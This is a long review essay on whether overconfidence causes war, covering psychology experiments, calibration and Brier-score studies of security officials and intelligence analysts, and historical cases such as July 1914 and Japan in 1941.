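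The researchers also measured testosterone, which some had proposed as a biological source of overconfidence. Men had higher levels and expected to do better, but within each sex, testosterone levels did not predict expectations. Later research gives little reason to revive the idea. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, a large randomised trial in men, tested for eight effects suggested by earlier studies, including effects on risk aversion and willingness to compete, and detected none. In *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of about 1,000 young adults, those with more testosterone in their hair reported slightly more aggressive behaviour, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for factors such as body mass and hormonal contraception.

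### Confidence in imagined crises

People playing a competitive game may attack simply because they want to win. For *Dead Certain*, Johnson and colleagues therefore asked 130 men, mostly students, at a Californian university to act as president of the United States in three invented crises. In one, Palestinian hijackers had forced an airliner bound for Tel Aviv to land in Saudi Arabia. In another, the Taliban were close to retaking Kabul. In the third, a newly elected socialist leader in Latin America had nationalised American companies.

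The participants could concede, negotiate or attack. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely their choice was to succeed. The last column of the table gives the correlation between that rating and how aggressive the choice was, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Crisis | Concede | Negotiate | Attack | Correlation of confidence with aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked airliner | 11.5% | 46.9% | 41.5% | 0.07 (not significant) |
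| Taliban advance | 10.0% | 46.9% | 43.1% | 0.17 |
| Latin American nationalisation | 9.3% | 73.6% | 17.1% | 0.18 |

Across the three crises combined, the correlation between confidence and aggression was 0.19, so when two participants differed in both, the more confident one was also the more aggressive about six times in ten. A questionnaire on everyday optimism did not predict aggression, so the link was specific to confidence in the chosen policy.

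Political ideology was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.31. On a 0-to-6 aggression scale, Republicans averaged 4.3, independents 3.9 and Democrats 3.3. Republicans were also more confident than Democrats. If one party is higher on both measures, confidence and aggression will be correlated in the whole group even if they are unrelated within each party.

That is close to what Johnson and colleagues found. The correlation between confidence and aggression was 0.04 among the 19 Republicans and 0.05 among the 55 Democrats, though it was 0.33 among the 33 independents. With groups this small, a modest link could easily go undetected. In a statistical model of the pooled results, confidence still predicted aggression after the researchers accounted for ideology. When they accounted for party instead, which left only 67 participants, the evidence for a link was weaker.

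Even a solid link between confidence and aggression need not involve error. A failed attack usually leaves people worse off than a failed negotiation, so a sensible person should want better odds before attacking. Suppose everyone judges the odds perfectly, and people attack only if they have at least a 70 percent chance of success but will negotiate with a 40 percent chance. The attackers will probably be more confident than the negotiators, even though nobody is overconfident.

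Johnson and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that concessions can be as costly as fighting, and that costs cannot explain why confidence differed by party. When they compared Republicans and Democrats who had made the same choice in the same crisis, the Republicans were more confident in all but one comparison, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Costs could also explain part of the link even if party explains another part.

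Another difficulty is that participants rated their confidence after choosing, so they may have talked themselves into their choice. Johnson and colleagues reply that this would raise confidence in every choice, not just the aggressive ones. That seems hasty, because a decision to bomb mountain passes in Afghanistan probably takes more justifying than a decision to sponsor talks. The theory that leaders persuade themselves a necessary policy will work would also predict higher confidence among participants who chose aggressive options.

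Johnson and colleagues say they measured confidence, not overconfidence. The crises were invented, so there was no true chance of success to compare with the participants' ratings.

### The feeling of power

Confidence may come partly from power. *The Psychology of Power* (Pomeroy 2021) draws on a psychological theory that control over resources makes people more optimistic, more alert to rewards and readier to trust their gut feelings, while a lack of power makes them more anxious and more careful in their thinking. Psychologists have produced such effects by asking people to recall a time when they felt powerful, or by giving some of them a better fallback option in a negotiation. Pomeroy argues that a state's relative power changes its leaders in the same way.

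He tested part of this argument in *Hawks Become Us*, which combines five surveys across the United States, China and Russia with an experiment on the American public. People who felt their state was stronger were more hawkish, meaning they put more faith in force and deterrence. This feeling was also linked to their views on specific questions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons against Iran.

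Surveys alone cannot show that power makes people hawkish, because hawks may seek power. Hanania (2022) found that think-tank staff were 0.47 standard deviations more hawkish than professors, and that professors who had worked for the federal government were more hawkish too. The most likely reason, on this evidence, is that people who favour intervention seek jobs with influence over policy. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning power at random. *Evolution, Sex and Narcissism* (2024), a comment on Pomeroy's article, raises a different concern, that evolution, gender or emotion might explain the pattern. In his reply, *The Sense of Power and Foreign Policy Hawkishness* (2024), Pomeroy maintains that a sense of strength makes people hawkish and a sense of weakness has the opposite effect.

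His later experiments suggest that people who feel powerful worry more about their rivals rather than less. In 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour was about to build its first nuclear bomb. All of them read that there was a 10 percent chance the neighbour would eventually use its nuclear weapons against them. Half read that their own country was much more powerful, and that an attack on the neighbour's nuclear sites had a 90 percent chance of stopping the programme. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10 percent chance. Those leading the more powerful country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher than the others did, on a scale from 0 to 10.

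A 2024 American version with 1,434 adults added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. Compared with that group, people leading a powerful country were slightly more inclined to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions, and more confident in their assessment. Their willingness to attack was also 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale.

The willingness to attack is weak evidence of a psychological effect, since an attack had a 90 percent chance of succeeding for the powerful country and a 5 percent chance for the weak one. The same problem weakens the proposed explanation that power makes people think intuitively. One measure of intuitive thinking was agreement that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. Anyone might agree with that if the action would probably succeed. The higher threat ratings are harder to attribute to the odds of success,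 but the differences were small.

Some evidence comes from people closer to government. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia's influence and military strength had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. The association held after accounting for ruling-party membership, though respondents could still have taken both beliefs from official rhetoric.

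If these findings hold up, a government may overrate both its own strength and its rival's hostility. That would be dangerous, because the government would see a stronger reason to fight and a better chance of winning. But the experiments do not show that feeling powerful makes people misjudge relative power. The participants had read how strong each country was, and the questions about the neighbour were about the threat it posed and what it would do.

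### Reading a rival's signals

A rival can try to correct a wrong belief about itself by sending a costly signal, an action that would be too burdensome for a state only pretending to have the intentions or strength it claims. Standard models assume that this burden makes the signal convincing to anyone. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this assumption with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people most likely to update their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

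Kertzer and colleagues connect this with motivated scepticism, a tendency to accept information that fits one's wider beliefs and dismiss information that does not. People can also polarise without wanting to protect a belief, if they disagree about what the signal means. Suppose a dove thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Iran's intentions are peaceful, and a hawk thinks the chance is 20 percent. Both believe a peaceful Iran would sign the agreement 80 percent of the time. The dove thinks a hostile Iran would sign only 20 percent of the time, but the hawk thinks it would sign 70 percent of the time and cheat.

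After Iran signs, the dove's estimate rises under Bayes' rule from 60 to about 86 percent, while the hawk's rises only from 20 to about 22. The gap between them grows from 40 points to more than 60, although both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions. If the hawk had shared the dove's view of how a hostile Iran would behave, his estimate would have risen to 50 percent. His assumption about cheating may still be biased, but polarisation alone doesn't show whether he has good reasons for it.

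Americans also seem to believe hostile signals more readily than other signals. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of the public, Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that people took other states' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of other signals. This would make them more likely to exaggerate a threat than to be complacent about a rival's intentions.

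Neither study tested beliefs about strength, but the same habits could plausibly affect those beliefs. For instance, a government convinced that its rival is backward might dismiss the rival's successful weapons test as staged. In *Beyond Power Politics*, Gries (2022) proposes that ideology motivates people's perceptions of national power as well as of threats. If so, ideology would give people another reason to resist such evidence.

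### When people underrate themselves

Psychologists have challenged the theory of positive illusions, on which Johnson's account of war depends, because each illusion can reverse. Moore and Healy collect evidence that people rank themselves below the median at hard tasks such as juggling and riding a unicycle, and that they underestimate their control over events when they have a lot of it. People also overestimate the chance of unlikely dangers, such as being injured in a terrorist attack or dying in the coming year. A general wish to feel good about oneself would not produce these errors.

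The results that most suggested vanity came from a narrow range of questions. According to Moore and Healy, researchers who reported the most striking overplacement tended to ask about fairly easy tasks, such as driving a car or getting along with others, while those who reported overestimation tended to use difficult trivia. If the two groups had swapped questions, they could have concluded that people are too modest.

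Their model of the quiz-taker shows what overplacement depends on. Let m be the score she expected everyone to get, and y her impression of her own score once she has finished. She is uncertain about how easy the quiz is, how much people differ from one another, and how accurate her impression is. If the variances S, L and E measure those three uncertainties, the model implies that

her estimate of her own score − her estimate of another person's = (y − m) × L / (S + L + E).

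If the three variances are equal and she expected to score 5 but the quiz felt like an 8, she will estimate that she scored one point higher than other people. She will see no difference if the quiz went as she expected or if she thinks everyone is equally able.

The players in the 2006 wargame ranked themselves before playing, so they had no impression of their own performance to go on. The simplest version of Moore and Healy's model predicts that they would place themselves in the middle on average, but they placed themselves well above it. The instructions may have made the game look easy. It is also possible that the players, or at least the men, already thought they were better than other people. The model allows for such a belief without explaining it. Moore and Healy's criticism therefore rules out a universal tendency to overrate oneself, but not the tendency Johnson and his colleagues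 observed.

The effect of difficulty also applies to bargaining. Moore and Healy report that when negotiators face a deadline, the buyer and seller each believe the time pressure will hurt them and help the other side. If a shared burden led two governments to think this way, each would underrate its own chances in a contest. That would widen the bargaining range and could make a settlement easier to reach.

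Overprecision seems more general. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but Moore and Healy found none that made people less sure than they should be. But many experiments cannot separate it from overestimation. About 74 percent of the overestimation studies Moore and Healy reviewed asked people how sure they were of individual answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of such an answer is both overestimating her performance and being overprecise. The confidence question in *Dead Certain* has a similar limitation. Even if researchers had known the true odds, an excessive rating could have meant that a participant overrated American power or that he was too certain of his own judgement.

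Some people are also probably not overconfident about everything. Li (2024) compared how people did at forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across the tasks. Overprecision may be more stable, depending on how researchers measure it. A leader who overrated himself in an election campaign might therefore judge an army realistically.

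### From volunteers to leaders

Several of these findings are weak on their own. *Dead Certain* found a link between confidence and aggression in two of three crises, and the increases in threat ratings in the power experiments were small. The link between confidence and aggression is more credible because it appeared in both a competitive game and imagined crises, although much the same team ran both studies. Independent researchers would need to repeat the wargame with a larger sample, and preferably raise or lower players' confidence at random, to show convincingly that confidence causes attacks.

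The participants also had little to lose, which can affect the results. In *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio*, Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues (2016) asked people to predict their scores on a reasoning test, and compared the predictions with the relative length of two fingers, a rough marker of exposure to testosterone before birth. People were too optimistic on average. Men whose finger lengths suggested high exposure were more overconfident than other men when no money was at stake, but less overconfident when their answers affected their pay.

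Higher stakes might make leaders more careful. But Jervis thinks that having a great deal to lose pressures leaders to deceive themselves, so higher stakes could also make them less accurate. A student deciding whether to attack in a questionnaire does not face a humiliated public if he backs down. Experiments like these could therefore overstate ordinary carelessness and understate motivated bias.

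Leaders also differ from volunteers in how they got their positions. Pomeroy cites research finding that people with dominant personalities sought power more, and that confident people seemed more competent to others, who then gave them more power. If politics selects for confidence, the average leader may be more confident than the average student. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1978 study by the political scientist Lloyd Etheredge of American officials' positions in 49 foreign policy crises between 1898 and 1968. Officials who were more domineering towards their subordinates were more likely to favour threatening or using force, and this trait alone predicted their preferences with more than 75 percent accuracy. The study supports a link between personality and aggression outside the laboratory, but domineering officials may judge the odds accurately and just be more willing to fight.

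Real leaders also have advisers, intelligence reports and time, while the participants in *Dead Certain* sat alone and could not talk to one another.

The experiments support the claim that people who are more confident of success tend to choose more aggressive policies, but they do not test whether leaders misjudge a measured military balance. Players in the wargame predicted their rank in an unfamiliar game, and researchers could compare these predictions with the results. Participants in the power experiments read the odds of a successful attack instead of estimating them. Testing whether people in government are overconfident requires their own judgements on questions with known answers, as in the survey of nearly 2,000 national security officials.

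## How well officials and analysts judge uncertainty

Researchers can assess officials' judgements with a calibration curve, which shows whether the officials were as certain as they should have been, and a Brier score, which measures how accurate they were.

### Calibration curves and Brier scores

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher groups statements by the probability people gave them and plots that probability on the horizontal axis against the share of each group that was true on the vertical axis. If people are well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, so 30 percent of the statements they gave a 30 percent chance are true. Underconfidence makes the curve steeper than the diagonal, while overconfidence makes it flatter, because fewer than 90 percent of the statements given a 90 percent chance are true and more than 10 percent of those given a 10 percent chance are true.

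The Brier score measures how far each judgement was from the answer. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The researcher takes the difference between that number and the stated probability, squares it, and averages the results over all the judgements. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst judges three statements:

| Statement | Her probability | Answer | Squared error | Probability moved halfway to 50% | Squared error |
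|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | True | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Second | 60% | True | 0.16 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Third | 80% | False | 0.64 | 65% | 0.42 |
| Average | | | 0.27 | | 0.24 |

Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, whatever the answers are. The analyst leaned the right way on two of the three statements but still did worse than that, because she was so sure of her wrong answer on the third. Her overconfidence hurt her score more than her knowledge helped it. If she had moved every probability halfway towards 50 percent, she would have scored 0.24.

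Three judgements are too few for a calibration curve, but the two measures are connected. If statements given a probability f prove true with frequency p, their average Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The last term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero only when f equals p. People therefore cannot expect to improve their scores by exaggerating their certainty or by hedging.

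To make useful estimates, a person needs both good calibration and what researchers call discrimination, the ability to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones. If 40 percent of the statements are true, a person who answers 40 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a true statement from a false one.

### A survey of 1,894 officials

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman gathered the judgements for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* between 2015 and 2023 at four military education programmes in Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. The 1,894 participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes more than 90 percent of students took part, so the results do not describe only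 the officials most eager to participate.

Each participant assessed 30 to 40 statements, giving the chance that each was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether more than thirty countries were participating in China's Belt and Road Initiative. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

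Of the statements that the officials judged 90 percent likely to be true, about 57 percent were true. Under the formula above, judgements like these have an average Brier score of about 0.35, slightly worse than the 0.335 that Friedman gives for picking probabilities at random. When officials gave a statement a 0 or 100 percent chance of being true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

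The average official's Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of officials scored worse than the 0.250 they would have received by answering 50 percent every time. They had useful knowledge, since they generally gave higher probabilities to statements that were more likely to be true, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit, as it did for the analyst in the table. About 96 percent would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgement.

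Friedman compared the officials with two other groups. One was 775 members of the public, recruited online, who took the same survey as one class at the National War College. The other came from the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. The research arm of the American intelligence agencies sponsored the project, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*.

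| Stated probability | True, officials | True, online public | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the public, although judging world affairs is part of their job. The comparison with the Good Judgment Project's forecasters is less reliable because they answered different questions, which may have been easier. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Behavioral Consequences of Quantifying Probability Assessments*, described these forecasters as slightly underconfident overall, whereas Friedman later called them moderately overconfident. On either account, they were much better calibrated than the officials.

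The unnatural task does not seem to explain why officials did badly. They usually predict events instead of answering factual questions, but they were even more overconfident on the survey's 2,546 forecasts, though these may have been harder. They also usually express doubt in words, but when some of them used a standard set of phrases from American intelligence instead of percentages, the statements they called "almost certain" were still false 32 percent of the time.

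Using numbers to express uncertainty may still make the problem somewhat worse. In the earlier experiment by Friedman and colleagues, 208 officials answered forty questions, some officials using percentages and others using words. Those who used percentages had Brier scores about 13 percent worse. They also took more extreme positions, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap. The gap was largest among the weakest judges and nearly absent among the better half.

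### Why the wording of a question matters

The officials made larger errors about statements they thought likely to be true than about those they thought unlikely. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, an error of 33 points, while statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 points. They seemed more willing to accept false statements than to reject true ones.

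This could have been due to how Friedman chose and worded his statements, so he tested that possibility by reversing some of them. Half of the participants might judge the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half judged the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Only one can be true, so the two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110 percent, and it was above 100 percent for 244 of them.

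He suggests that people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they may tend to agree with whatever they are asked to consider. Neither explanation requires people to want a particular answer, so this looks like an unmotivated bias.

The effect could nevertheless produce mutual optimism. Suppose two governments each ask their staff, "What are the chances that we would win?" If both staffs give estimates that are 5 points too high, the two estimates add up to 110 percent, even though nobody has favoured their own country. In the bargaining model, that 10-point disagreement could prevent a settlement if the stakes were high enough.

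A government that asks instead whether its rival is about to acquire a dangerous weapon may get too high an estimate of the probability for the same reason. The bias can therefore make officials overrate their own side on one question and exaggerate a threat on another. Friedman recommends asking analysts to divide 100 percent among all the possibilities. In 2002, for example, American analysts could have estimated how likely it was that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for centrifuges, rockets or something else.

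### Scores for real intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies rarely score their forecasts for accuracy, and when outsiders have done so, the results have not always shown overconfidence. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts written between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The analysts worked in a Canadian government unit that produces assessments for senior officials. The internal versions of their reports gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

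The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes divided the score into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The first number is the score the analysts would have received if they had assigned every event a probability equal to the overall rate at which the events occurred. They improved on that by 0.182 because they were good at telling which events would happen. Poor calibration, mostly underconfidence, worsened their score by only 0.016.

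Mandel and Barnes removed most of that error by making the forecasts more extreme. They raised the odds in each forecast to the power of 2.2, which turns a probability of 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1) into about 92 percent (about 11 to 1). The typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose the power that worked best on these same forecasts, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

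The sample also left out some unclear forecasts, but this does not explain the good results. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too imprecise for the coders to say clearly whether they had come true, and about a sixth of all unconditional forecasts used words like "could" or "might" and had no number. When Mandel and Barnes gave the ambiguous outcomes partial scores, the average Brier score rose only to 0.090. Treating the vague forecasts as 50 percent judgements raised it to 0.097.

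According to Friedman's summary, American forecasts have a more mixed record. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint assessments by American intelligence agencies. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. They come closer than most to assessing a rival's strength, but overconfidence alone does not show whether the analysts expected too many nuclear weapons or too few.

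Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by American analysts. The analysts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. With so few forecasts, luck can have a large effect on the results for any one subject. Even if an analyst is perfectly calibrated and gives each of ten independent events a 90 percent chance, two or more will fail to happen about a quarter of the time.

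### Why the results conflict

The officials in the survey answered quickly and on their own. Friedman describes their answers as intuitions, the first step in a judgement that officials might later revise. In the Canadian case, a manager reviewed each forecast and could change it, and analysts had usually discussed it with other experts. Friedman suggests that this kind of process may check people's natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

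The pattern of the Canadian errors fits this explanation. Analysts were more underconfident about forecasts that mattered more to policymakers and about harder forecasts, although people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts followed a professional norm of caution, probably because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical readers. Yet the analysts gave few probabilities between 40 and 60 percent, so they were not simply playing safe. If they made their forecasts less confident to avoid blame, their underconfidence was a motivated bias, but it protected the analysts rather than favouring either side in a conflict.

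However, review cannot be the whole explanation. National Intelligence Estimates also go through extensive review, and Miller found that the early ones on proliferation were overconfident.

The two groups also differed in what they knew. The Canadian analysts were specialists writing about their own regions, many with postgraduate degrees, and senior analysts produced 68 percent of the forecasts. The officials in the survey were mostly military officers answering questions about everything from Saudi oil exports to Syrian refugees. The analysts could also choose what to forecast and may have avoided questions they had little to say about, while the survey participants had to answer whatever Friedman asked.

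Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain the underconfidence, because it was greater on the harder forecasts. But the harder ones may still have been fairly easy. In a random pair of harder forecasts, one of an event that happened and one of an event that did not, the analysts would have rated the first event more likely about 91 percent of the time. The Brier scores of 0.280 and 0.074 therefore reflect different questions as well as different people and procedures. A better test would have the same analysts answer the same questions alone and then again after review.

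An organisation needs to know its own forecasting record before it corrects its estimates. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat its chances as closer to 60 percent than 90. That would have helped most of the people he surveyed, but a minister who applied it to the Canadian reports would have made good forecasts worse. If an analyst in that unit said 75 percent, the minister should have moved the estimate up to around 90.

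Good reports also make little difference if leaders decide by instinct. Friedman notes that senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

### What training can do

Friedman also tested whether officials could correct their overconfidence if they knew about it. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen participants spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been far too certain and looking at a calibration curve that showed it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 participants who did not see the material.

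The briefing worked mainly by making people more cautious. The average judgement was 28 points away from 50 percent in the untrained group and 23 points away in the trained group, and this difference accounts for about 91 percent of the improvement. The trained group knew no more about world affairs, and it still scored worse than it would have by answering 50 percent to every question. The same briefing would probably have worsened the judgements of the Canadian analysts, who were already too cautious.

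More extensive courses have also helped. Friedman reports that Megan Kelly and David Mandel found that a course of six instructional videos significantly improved intelligence analysts' accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of online training on cognitive biases did significantly better than those who did not take it.

The best evidence that such gains last comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose training, according to Friedman, durably improved geopolitical forecasting. His own participants took only one survey, so he could not tell whether the two-minute briefing taught them a lasting skill or just made them careful for the next half hour or so. They were also students at the time and may have been more open to advice than officials on the job. Calibration training usually gives people repeated feedback on their own judgements, but few security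 agencies collect the data this requires. Friedman reports that the American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting it, for fear that the results would expose analysts to excessive criticism.

How analysts present their estimates may also affect decisions. Friedman and colleagues gave 199 students in a military programme a scenario about a possible hostage rescue, with the chances described in words for some and in percentages for others. Support for the rescue averaged 5.3 out of 7 among those who read words and 4.5 among those who read percentages, who were also more willing to wait for further information. Although people may be more overconfident when they write down numbers themselves, they seem to be more careful when they read numbers from someone else. That caution is not always an advantage, since some risky operations are worth attempting.

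### Too much certainty does not favour one side

The survey and the intelligence studies mainly measure overprecision about world affairs. They do not show that officials overrate their own countries, because an overly certain judgment can favour either side.

In the earlier example, a state can safely demand 55, or it can demand 85 and risk a war worth only 45 to it if the rival is strong. The larger demand yields more on average as long as the chance that the rival is strong is below 75 percent.

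Suppose the leader is 90 percent sure that the rival is weak, but judgements like his are right only 57 percent of the time. He demands 85, expecting a 10 percent chance of war, when the real chance is 43 percent. Now suppose he is 90 percent sure that the rival is strong, and such judgements are again right only 57 percent of the time. He demands only 55, but if he had put the chance at 57 percent, he would have risked demanding 85. His overconfidence leads him to underestimate the risk of war in the first case and to demand too little in the second.

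Overprecision can still be dangerous. In the dissertation *Certainty and War*, Robert Schub argues that a leader's certainty about an adversary helps keep the peace when the information justifies it, but that leaders are often more certain than their information warrants. Friedman's findings about officials are consistent with this.

A few of the survey's questions touched on relative strength, including one that asked for the chances that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The article gives no separate result for this question, and a single answer would show little anyway, because an official who gave too high a probability might have overrated the alliance, been too sure of a half-remembered figure, or just agreed with the statement.

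To detect bias towards one's own side, researchers would need to ask many questions about the strength of both sides, each asked in both directions, and preferably compare the answers with those of equally well-informed neutral officials. Surveying officials in rival states would also help. Friedman acknowledges that his results may not apply to countries such as China that do not send officials to colleges linked to NATO. For now, the evidence on whether leaders favour their own side comes mainly from the decisions they made before and during wars.

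## Leaders who overrated their own side

A leader who predicted victory and lost may have been biased, but he may also have lacked information or had bad luck. To show bias, a historian needs evidence that better information reached the leader and that he discounted it for some reason other than its quality. A leader can reasonably doubt a report because its source has often been wrong, but he is biased if he doubts it because believing it would mean calling off the war.

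Leaders rarely leave a clear record of their reasons. Jervis notes that historians have to separate a statesman's true beliefs from those he only wants others to think he holds. Some leaders also have no definite view at first and develop one that fits what they have already done. A confident memorandum written after the decision to attack may therefore be a result of that decision rather than a reason for it.

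Information can also get lost before it reaches the leader. During the Vietnam War, Walt Rostow, an official who favoured bombing North Vietnam, suppressed a report by the government's Policy Planning Council arguing strongly that bombing would not work. Palaima (2005), in *US fights not for freedom*, writes that it never reached President Lyndon Johnson. If Rostow hid the report because he disliked its conclusion, he acted out of bias. Johnson could not have discounted a report he never saw, but there were other reasons for doubt. Government auditors calculated that the United States was spending $6.60 for every dollar of damage it inflicted.

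### Two wars and two crises

In *Who dares wins*, Dominic Johnson (2004) tests his theory of positive illusions by comparing two wars, the First World War and Vietnam, with two crises that ended without war, Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962. He concludes that positive illusions strongly influenced the leaders who went to war, but were held in check during the two crises.

Palaima, reviewing Johnson's book on the same cases, lists the signs of overconfidence that Johnson looks for: overrating one's own side, underrating the enemy, neglecting intelligence, and mutual optimism. Johnson also considers other explanations for each case, such as ignorance of critical information, domestic politics, and groupthink (the pressure to agree within a close-knit group). Palaima thinks positive illusions still play a role after Johnson accounts for these.

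Johnson learns more by including crises that ended peacefully than he could from a list of wars. But he has only four cases, and someone who labelled two of them "overconfident" at random would pick exactly the two wars one time in six. Johnson also knew the outcomes when he chose the cases and judged how confident the leaders were. A researcher who knows that a war followed may overlook the doubts leaders expressed alongside their boasts.

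The cases also differ in ways unrelated to confidence. The Cuban crisis could have ended in nuclear war. In the bargaining model, if the prize is worth 100 and war would do 60 in damage to each side, both sides prefer some settlement to war, however much they disagree about the odds of winning. American and Soviet leaders could both have been overconfident in 1962 and still have had good reason to back down.

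At Munich, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia instead of fighting. The British at the time greatly overestimated what German bombers could do to London. Jervis argues that if the two governments had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, when the balance favoured them and victory might have been fairly quick. The case fits Johnson's claim that leaders with fewer illusions about their strength are less likely to fight, but these leaders may have underestimated their strength rather than judged it accurately.

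A stronger test would use crises drawn at random from a long list. Readers who did not know how each crisis ended would then rate the leaders' confidence, using only documents written before the outcome.

### July 1914

Johnson counts 1914 as a clear case of overconfidence. In his analysis for RSIS, he writes that Russia may have had the fewest illusions of any great power by then, but still planned to attack Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time in a three-pronged offensive. German leaders expected Britain to stay neutral and had some hope of keeping France and even Russia out of the war.

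Jervis suspects that these German hopes were not decisive, because Germany would probably have fought even if its leaders had known that all three powers would oppose them. He gives more weight to errors about how the war would go. Governments thought that striking first would bring a major advantage, which made the crisis hard to stop once it became severe. He thinks they might well have held back if they had known that the fighting would last four years, and in that sense he accepts that misperception caused the war.

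Some people inside these governments apparently did foresee a longer war. In a foreword reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation 4.4* (2024), the military historian Hew Strachan writes that the men called up in the summer of 1914 hoped to be home by Christmas. But he says many staff planners had studied the alliances and the effects of industry on warfare and doubted that the fighting could end so quickly. This conflicts with Jervis's statement that all the participants expected a short war. Strachan's view may be better founded, since he cites a 1995 study of the German general staff, published seven years after Jervis's article.

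The planners' doubts meet only part of the test for bias. They suggest that better information existed, but not that ministers saw it and rejected it because it was unwelcome. A planner could also doubt that the war would be short and still recommend a rapid attack. If he thought his country would lose a long war, a gamble on a quick victory might look like its only chance. War plans for a fast offensive therefore do not prove that the planners expected it to succeed.

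The main rival explanation is that some leaders went to war because they feared the future. According to Jervis, Austria-Hungary and Germany attacked largely because they believed events were moving against them. German leaders saw their choice as "world power or decline" and thought they would soon be unable to win quickly.

A government can reason this way without overrating its army. Suppose it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 30 percent chance in five years. If the prize is worth 100 and the losses from fighting amount to 10, a war is worth 40 now and 20 later. As long as peace lasts, the government keeps half the prize, worth 50. If it expects peace to last, it should wait. But if it thinks the chance of a later war is more than one in three, waiting is worth less than 40 on average, and attacking now looks better.

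The government in this example could still be making a serious mistake by exaggerating how fast its rivals are growing or how likely they are to attack, and so underrating its own future position. German leaders may have made that mistake while also overrating what an offensive could achieve immediately. Jervis partly links the two beliefs, since a government that expects offensives to succeed will worry more about a rival's future attack.

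The evidence from 1914 supports the claim that leaders badly misjudged military capabilities. It gives much less support to the claim that positive illusions were the cause, since fear of decline explains much of the same behaviour and the leaders' private expectations remain in dispute. Jervis notes that even the gloomy predictions of the British foreign secretary and the German chancellor may not have been their considered judgements.

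### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders had much clearer warnings. In late August 1941 the Total War Research Institute, a government body, concluded that Japan would lose any war with the United States. The history blog post *Momentum to War* (Friar Musings, 2026) adds that the War Ministry and the army's intelligence staff reached similar estimates. A blog is a weak source for such an important claim, but Wada's *Japanese Perspective of Total War* also describes a prewar forecast of a long, total war.

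In the summer of 1941, Japan's leaders misjudged how the United States would respond to their expansion, even though they had good intelligence. Moriyama, in *Japan’s Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, explains that the army and navy wanted to expand into Southeast Asia without a decisive confrontation with Britain or the United States. They had concluded, partly from decoded foreign messages, that they could do so as long as they left British territory and the Dutch East Indies alone. When Japan stationed troops in southern French Indochina in July, the United States froze Japanese assets and in effect cut off Japan's oil.

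Japan's political system made it difficult for anyone to act on the forecasts of defeat, even after the embargo, when they should have carried a lot of weight. Moriyama describes a prime minister with no authority over his colleagues and a cabinet that could not decide anything if one member disagreed. The army and navy staffs answered separately to the emperor. To avoid dissent, officials wrote policy papers that included both sides of an argument or postponed the decision. A government like this could fail to decide how to respond to an accurate forecast even if nobody thought it was wrong.

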